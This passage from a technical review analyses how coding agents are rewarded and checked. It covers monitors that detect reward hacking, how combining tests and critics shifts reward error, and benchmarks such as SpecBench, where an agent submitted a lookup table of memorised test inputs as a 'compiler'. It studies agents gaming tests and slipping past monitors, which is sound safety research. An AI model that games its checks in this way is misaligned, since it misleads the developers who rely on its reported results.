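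The monitor checks each trajectory for this kind of behaviour using a record of the agent's commands, the files it opened and edited, its network access and its final patch. The team keeps a list of suspicious patterns, with the evidence that would reveal each one and the action to take. When a trajectory matches a serious pattern, the system reduces its reward.

*The Verification Horizon* compares training with and without the monitor on three benchmarks. A solution that passes the tests is "hacked" if it triggers the monitor and "clean" otherwise, so each overall pass rate is the sum of the clean and hacked rates.

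| Benchmark | Clean, without → with monitor | Hacked, without → with monitor | All passes, without → with monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 36.49% → 64.98% | 41.35% → 0.70% | 77.84% → 65.68% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 50.73% → 66.33% | 23.76% → 0.84% | 74.49% → 67.17% |
| SWE-bench Pro | 33.43% → 50.27% | 20.61% → 0.13% | 54.04% → 50.40% |
| Average | 40.22% → 60.53% | 28.57% → 0.56% | 68.79% → 61.09% |

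With the monitor, the share of clean solutions rose by 20 points, while the average pass rate fell by 7.7 points. A developer who looked only at test results would have concluded that the monitor made the agent worse. During training without the monitor, the pass rate could stay high even as the share of clean solutions fell sharply, so the same developer would have had little sign that the agent was relying more on shortcuts.

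These results depend on the monitor being accurate, because the team used it both to train the agent and to decide which solutions were clean. A shortcut that the monitor misses would count as clean in both training and evaluation, and an honest attempt that matched one of its patterns would count as hacked. The drop from 28.57% to 0.56% shows that the agent largely stopped doing what the monitor detects. Someone would need to check a sample of the clean solutions by another method to find out whether the agent also stopped taking shortcuts in general.

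The team also found that the share of attempts triggering the monitor, whether or not they passed, fell from 37.8% to 1.3%. *hacktrace* (2026) argues for monitoring unsuccessful shortcuts as well. Training should discourage failed attempts to cheat too, and a monitor trained only on successful cheating may miss them.

### Changing the verifier as the agent improves

After each stage of training, another agent reviews a sample of recent trajectories, prioritizing those that passed or triggered the monitor. The Qwen Team adds any recurring new shortcuts to the monitor's list before training continues. *The Verification Horizon* argues more broadly that no fixed verifier can guide an improving agent indefinitely. Training rewards the agent for finding the gaps between the verifier and what people want. A verifier developed on weaker agents may also lose its ability to distinguish between a stronger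 agent's attempts, as happened with the patch judges described earlier.

The team saw such a gap when it trained agents to build web pages. The agents learned to write longer and longer code when the judge assessed source code and screenshots, because this raised their scores. Output length stayed stable and test scores were higher when the judge was based on a system that clicked through the pages and recorded what happened.

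Updating a verifier doesn't necessarily make it better, though. In Behavioral Self-Rewarding, the judge changes as the agent trains because they are the same model. Every ten training steps, Wu and colleagues checked 200 of the judge's comparisons against the verdicts of a separate model, Kimi K2.5. Agreement was generally around 0.6 to 0.7 F1 but slipped later in training. The judge remained useful, since the agent was still improving, but getting better at fixing bugs evidently didn't increase the model's agreement with Kimi K2.5.

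The Qwen Team's monitoring experiment compares a regularly updated monitor with no monitor, so it also leaves open how much of the improvement a fixed list of patterns would have achieved.

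## Does combining the signals reduce reward error or move it elsewhere?

Hybrid selection and hybrid rewards have both raised benchmark scores, meaning more submitted patches pass the hidden tests. But reward error depends on what the task required, so combining the signals could raise scores while leaving that error unchanged or shifting it to patches that nobody thinks to check.

The argument for combining tests and critics is that they fail for largely unrelated reasons. Tests give wrong results when they omit an important check or require something the issue never mentioned. A critic gives wrong results when it misreads the code or relies on the agent's account of its work. An agent's confident closing message can't make a failing test pass, and a critic can still catch bad code that the tests don't cover, so a wrong patch would have to get past both. R2E-Gym's results are consistent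 with this argument, since the gain from combining the signals was almost the sum of their separate gains.

Tests and critics may make the same mistakes, which would limit how much combining them reduces reward error. Most critics learned to judge success from test results, so they may approve the same wrong patches that tests pass. Test writers and critics also read the same issue, and a vague issue can mislead both. During training, the agent changes while the critic stays the same, and each update favours whatever earned a high reward, including mistakes that neither signal catches. Combining the signals would then remove the errors that were easy to find and leave the ones both signals share.

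### What the overlap is worth

In an invented example, 400 of 1,000 patches are correct. The tests accept 90% of the correct patches and 10% of the wrong ones, while a critic accepts 90% of the correct patches and 30% of the wrong ones.

| Rule | Correct patches rejected | Wrong patches accepted | Total error | Share of accepted patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests alone | 40 | 60 | 10.0% | 86% |
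| Critic alone | 40 | 180 | 22.0% | 67% |
| Both must accept, independent errors | 76 | 18 | 9.4% | 95% |
| Both must accept, shared false positives | 76 | 54 | 13.0% | 86% |

If the two signals' errors are independent, requiring both to accept a patch removes 42 false positives but adds 36 false negatives, so the total number of errors falls by only 6. In the last row, the critic accepts 90% of both the wrong and the correct patches that pass the tests, so requiring its approval rejects a tenth of the passing patches without making the rest more likely to be correct.

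The critic accepts 180 of the 600 wrong patches in both cases. The cases differ only in how many of those 180 also pass the tests. In this example, requiring both signals lowers total error only if the critic accepts fewer than 40% of the wrong patches that pass the tests.

Requiring both signals to accept a patch produces less error when their false negatives overlap. If the critic rejects the same 40 correct patches that fail the tests, requiring both rejects no additional correct patches. With 18 false positives, total error would fall to 5.8%.

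Total error also gives equal weight to both kinds of mistake, though they are rarely equally harmful. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) points out that false negatives deny credit to correct solutions, while false positives can limit the accuracy that repeated sampling can reach. If a developer keeps generating patches until one is accepted, and the rates above apply to every attempt, the accepted patch is correct 86% of the time with tests alone. Using two independent signals raises this to 95%, a clear improvement for the developer even though total error hardly changes.

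For training, the answer depends on whether the reward errors are random or systematic. Zhang and colleagues cite two analyses of learning from faulty rewards. If the errors are random, whether GRPO learns depends on the gap between the acceptance rates for correct and wrong attempts. That gap is 0.80 with tests alone, 0.78 when tests are combined with an independent critic, and 0.72 when the two share false positives, so adding the critic does not help. If the errors are systematic, false negatives mainly delay learning, while false positives can stall it or make it collapse. In that case, it would be worth accepting more false negatives to reduce false positives.

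The share of rewarded patches that are wrong is also higher on hard tasks than on average. Suppose only 1% of attempts at a task are correct and the same acceptance rates apply. Tests alone would reward 11 wrong patches for every correct one. Adding a second signal with independent errors would reduce this to between three and four, but if both signals accepted the same wrong patches, it would stay at 11. A second signal can help most on such tasks, but even with independent errors, most rewarded patches would still be wrong.

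### Why benchmark scores can't show the overlap

The most important number is how often a critic accepts wrong patches that pass the hidden tests. Standard benchmarks can't measure this because they count those patches as correct, so a critic that accepts them gets a better Best@K and AUC than one that rejects them.

Suppose that on 20 of a benchmark's 100 tasks, the hidden tests pass a wrong patch and fail the correct one. On the other 80 tasks, two critics each choose a correct patch 60 times. On the 20 faulty tasks, critic A always picks the wrong patch that passes, and critic B always picks the correct one. A scores 80% on the benchmark and B scores 60%, but if the patches were judged by what the issues asked for, A would score 60% and B would score 80%.

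R2E-Gym's gain therefore shows that generated tests and a critic make different mistakes when predicting the hidden tests' verdicts. The gain can't reveal mistakes that the critic shares with the hidden tests. SWE-RM's gain as a training reward has the same limitation because it was also measured with hidden tests.

Studies of faulty rewards often measure error against tests that may themselves be wrong. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes an experiment that replaces test execution with a model that predicts whether each test would pass. Comparing these predictions with the actual test results gives the model's precision and recall throughout training. These scores don't measure how well the tests match the task.

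Audits come closer to answering this question, but they mostly find errors on which the signals disagree. In the SWE-Gym audit, the two auditing models agreed that about 37% of the passing patches were correct. If any of those patches were wrong, the audit missed them, because it can't detect errors that the tests and both models share.

### Evidence from outside the tests

Measuring the overlap requires labels that come from neither the tests nor the critic. The study by Shi and colleagues at Google comes closest to scoring a hybrid by human review, although it was presented as a test of a judge. By the engineers' labels, accepting all 115 patches that passed the reproduction test would have meant 71 errors. Also requiring the judge's approval would have reduced the errors to 25 (22 invalid patches accepted and three valid ones rejected).

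This large reduction shows that the judge didn't simply repeat the test's mistakes. But a single reproduction test let through many wrong patches for the judge to catch, and the engineers' corrections to the rubrics also lowered the total, which would otherwise have been roughly 34 errors. The sample included no patches that had failed the test, so it can't show whether the judge was worse than usual at recognising wrong patches that passed.

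Li's review of disputed verdicts also supports this. GPT-5.5 disagreed with the tests far more often on passing patches that most judges had rejected than on those all the judges had accepted, so the judges' rejections seem to catch many of the tests' false positives. But correcting for the tests' apparent mistakes lowered the judges' average false-positive rates by only two to four points, so the judges make many mistakes too.

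But a fault that the tests, the judges and GPT-5.5 all missed would appear as agreement. A review of disagreements would skip the 139 patches in Li's sample on which the tests and all the judges agreed, even though human reviewers could learn the most about shared errors from those patches.

Li also measured the effect of combining judges. On τ-bench's retail tasks, individual judges misestimated the gap between two customer-service agents by 2 to 27 points. Requiring three of the four judges to accept a conversation cut the error to 0.5 points, because their biases partly cancelled out. On SWE-bench, the judges' biases were mostly in the same direction. A majority vote of three judges had an average error of 4.3 points, compared with 3.8 for a single judge and 3.0 when the judges' stated probabilities were averaged. These figures concern comparisons between agents, but they show that adding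 verifiers doesn't guarantee a smaller error.

### Lessons from independent programs

Software engineers faced a similar question with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the versions vote on each output. This can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. In 1986, Knight and Leveson had 27 programmers implement a specification for a missile-launch decision, and found that the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than would be expected by chance.

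Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million test inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of the shared failures came from parts of the specification that were hard or ambiguous. Voting still reduced failures from an average of 387 inputs for a single program to 131 for a group of three. About two-thirds of the possible groups had no failures.

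Using different models doesn't remove the overlap in failures. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. Programs from different models were more diverse, but they still failed the same tests far more often than they would if their failures were independent.

These results concern programs, and a test and a critic differ from each other more than two programs do. They still share a source of error, though, because anyone who checks a patch starts from the same issue. In *ExecCritic* (2026), one agent writes tests and another repairs the code, and the repair agent can't change the tests to suit its patch. The paper states that this separation doesn't make the agents' errors statistically independent, since both may misread the issue in the same way.

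### What a critic inherits from its labels

When a wrong patch passes the hidden tests, it is labeled a success in the critic's training data. A critic that predicted those labels perfectly would accept every wrong patch that the tests accept, so it would add nothing as a second check on the same tests.

Real critics predict the labels imperfectly, which can make them more accurate than the labels. Suppose 100 wrong patches share a recognisable flaw, such as ignoring one of a function's arguments. If the tests happen to catch 80 of them, the critic's training data contains 80 failures and 20 passes with the same flaw. Because the critic can't predict which ones the tests will miss, it should learn to score all of them at about 0.2, and would then correctly reject the 20 that passed. If the tests catch only 10, the critic should learn a score of about 0.9 and accept nearly all of them. Label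 errors that follow no pattern can average out, but the critic learns gaps in the tests that recur across many tasks.

SWE-RM's labels have one such gap, because they don't reflect damage to code that used to work. Running regression tests would correct this, but adding more data with the same labels wouldn't.

The SWE-Gym audit suggests that false negatives have several causes. About half of the faulty verdicts involved behaviour that the issue didn't ask for. Unspecified interfaces, exact strings and arbitrary design choices each appeared in about a fifth, and some verdicts had more than one cause. A critic can hardly predict an exact error message that appears nowhere in the task, so those labels may act as noise. But a critic trained on the never-solved tasks, where these faults were concentrated, could learn to give low scores to reasonable work on similar tasks. Shum and colleagues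 probably reduced this problem by dropping tasks that no attempt had solved.

The critic and the tests should share fewer errors in selection than in training. A selector combines the critic with generated tests, which have their own faults. A training reward usually combines the critic with hidden tests, the same kind of signal used to label the critic's training data. Good results from hybrid selection are therefore weak evidence that a hybrid reward will have less error.

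A critic trained on code survival gets its labels from people, who also make mistakes but may notice faults that the tests missed. Wang and colleagues found that critics trained only on benchmark trajectories predicted survival at close to chance. This suggests that critics learn different things from the two kinds of label, although real conversations also differ from benchmark tasks in other ways. The survival critic also learns from a model's judgments, because o3 supplied its behavioural labels. On SWE-bench, Wang and colleagues counted a choice as correct if it passed the hidden tests, so their results can't show whether this critic catches more of the tests' false positives.

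### Where each rule leaves its error

The way a system combines its signals determines which mistakes remain.

| Rule | Correct patches it loses | Wrong patches it lets through |
|---|---|---|
| Require both | Those that either signal rejects | Those that both accept |
| Shortlist by critic, then test | Those the critic ranks too low | Shortlisted patches that do best on the tests |
| Test, then break ties by critic | Those that fail a faulty test | Those that tie for first on the tests and please the critic |
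| Add scores, with tests dominant | Those that fail a faulty test, though in training a high critic score can still earn them credit | Those that pass; in training, also convincing failures |
| A model proposes a fault, execution confirms it | Few, if the confirmed fault really matters | Those with faults that no model proposes or no script can show |

R2E-Gym's rule shortlists patches and then uses the critic to break ties, so it can lose a correct patch at either stage. When selecting a patch, adding the test and critic scores amounts to breaking ties, but in training the size of the critic score also matters.

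Requiring both signals suits a developer who has many attempts and can discard some correct ones. It suits training less well when correct attempts are rare, because discarding the only success in a group removes the example the agent most needs. If the tests often reject correct patches, as they did in SWE-Gym, neither requiring both signals nor breaking ties will recover them.

*Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) measured directly how confirmation by execution changes the mix of errors. It used a language model to write new tests to block patches that exploited weak ones. The official fix clearly passed or failed 105 of the new tests. It failed 65, which a filter discarded as too strict. In three runs with this filter, a judge's prediction that a test would block the exploit was right in 26 of the 42 cases that execution could settle. In the other 16, the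 test was too weak, and both the official fix and the exploit passed it.

Execution can also fail without anyone noticing. A script in the same audit applied whichever parts of a patch fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests without reporting an error. As a result, some verdicts that appeared to be about the exploits were based on only fragments of the patches.

Disagreement between the signals can also help repair them. *CWE-bench* (2026), a benchmark for fixing security flaws, used panels of judges to examine its test-based verifiers. Each judge could build the patched project and run the verifier. People then reviewed the attempts on which the panel and the verifier disagreed, and found faults in both. They added checks for incomplete repairs, replaced checks that assumed the official patch's structure, and corrected the judges' rubrics. The final score uses only the programmatic verifier,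 so a patch can't gain credit just because a judge finds it convincing.

This approach corrects a verifier for every later patch, whereas a critic's score helps with only one patch. It still misses mistakes that the panel and the verifier share, so reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two agree.

False positives may be especially likely to escape notice. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* reports 28 verifier defects, of which 24 were false negatives and only two were false positives. The team had first blamed the model in all but one case. One useful warning sign was that several separately written programs agreed with each other but not with the expected answer. A wrongly accepted solution looks like a success, so people have less reason to investigate it than a wrongly rejected one. The small number of false positives may therefore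 partly reflect how people look for defects.

### What training pressure adds

The calculations so far assume a fixed set of patches, but training and large-scale selection shift that set towards patches that score well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect for language models answering text prompts. The study used a large reward model in place of human judgment to supply the "gold" score, and trained smaller proxy models on its preferences between pairs of answers. It then optimised answers against the proxies, either by picking the best of many or by reinforcement learning. The gold score rose and then fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

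For picking the best of n answers, the gold score followed this curve:

gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, α is the initial rate of improvement, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors erode that improvement. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then declines. For n attempts, d² = ln(n) − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for 16 attempts, 2.3 for 26, and 10 for 60,000, the most that Gao and colleagues tried. Choosing among 16 or 26 patches therefore applies only mild pressure by comparison. The gold score may still peak early with a poor critic, since early versions of SWE-RM trained on little data sometimes chose worse patches as the number of attempts grew towards 32.

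The experiment also helps identify which errors can make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent random noise, both normally distributed with equal variance. Each extra point of proxy score then brings half a point of gold score on average. Noise makes progress slower than it appears, but it can't make the gold score fall. Gao and colleagues saw it fall, so their proxies must have had other errors, such as overrating features that the model could learn to produce. Averaging in a second signal can reduce random noise, but to prevent the fall, the second signal has to score those features differently from the first.

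That experiment used models much weaker than today's and did not involve tests. However, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that later researchers found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) measured how far coding agents' success on visible tests overstates their success on the full task. Its 30 tasks range from a JSON parser to an operating-system kernel. The agent can run the visible tests, which check features individually, but not the held-out tests, which use the same features together. In a database task, for example, the visible tests check joining and grouping separately, and a held-out query needs both. Every combination follows from the written specification, so a complete solution should pass both sets.

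Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the held-out tests. For Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points under three ways of searching for solutions. Stronger models had smaller gaps, though none reached zero. The gap tended to be larger on bigger programs, although program size explained only about a fifth of the variation. In one extreme case, an agent submitted a 2,900-line "compiler" that was a lookup table of memorised test inputs.

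More searching didn't reliably close the gap, and the worst cases often got worse. Always keeping the version with the best visible score produced the largest gap for Codex, but did better than a branching search for OpenCode. Zhao and colleagues call the gap reward hacking, but it also includes ordinary failures to make separate features work together. Their agents could also see the tests, which a coding agent in reinforcement learning usually can't. SpecBench shows how misleading a single signal can become when agents optimize for it, but doesn't test whether a critic would have helped.

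The SWE-Gym training runs gave a more reassuring result. Zhang and colleagues applied their extra tests to patches from models trained without them. On the tasks they covered, the extra tests rejected about 19% of the passing patches throughout training, so the agent was learning neither to avoid those faults nor to exploit them more often. The runs lasted only 80 steps with a 9-billion-parameter model, and the result might differ with longer training or a stronger model.

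A hybrid has an extra weakness because the critic's errors can change as the agent changes. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) reports that critics of unfinished attempts can be sensitive to changes in the agent or the software around it. Li's judges accepted more wrong patches from stronger agents. If the critic's false-positive rate rises like this during training, a combination that starts out like the third row of the invented table could become more like the fourth. The agent's test and critic scores might both keep improving while this happens.
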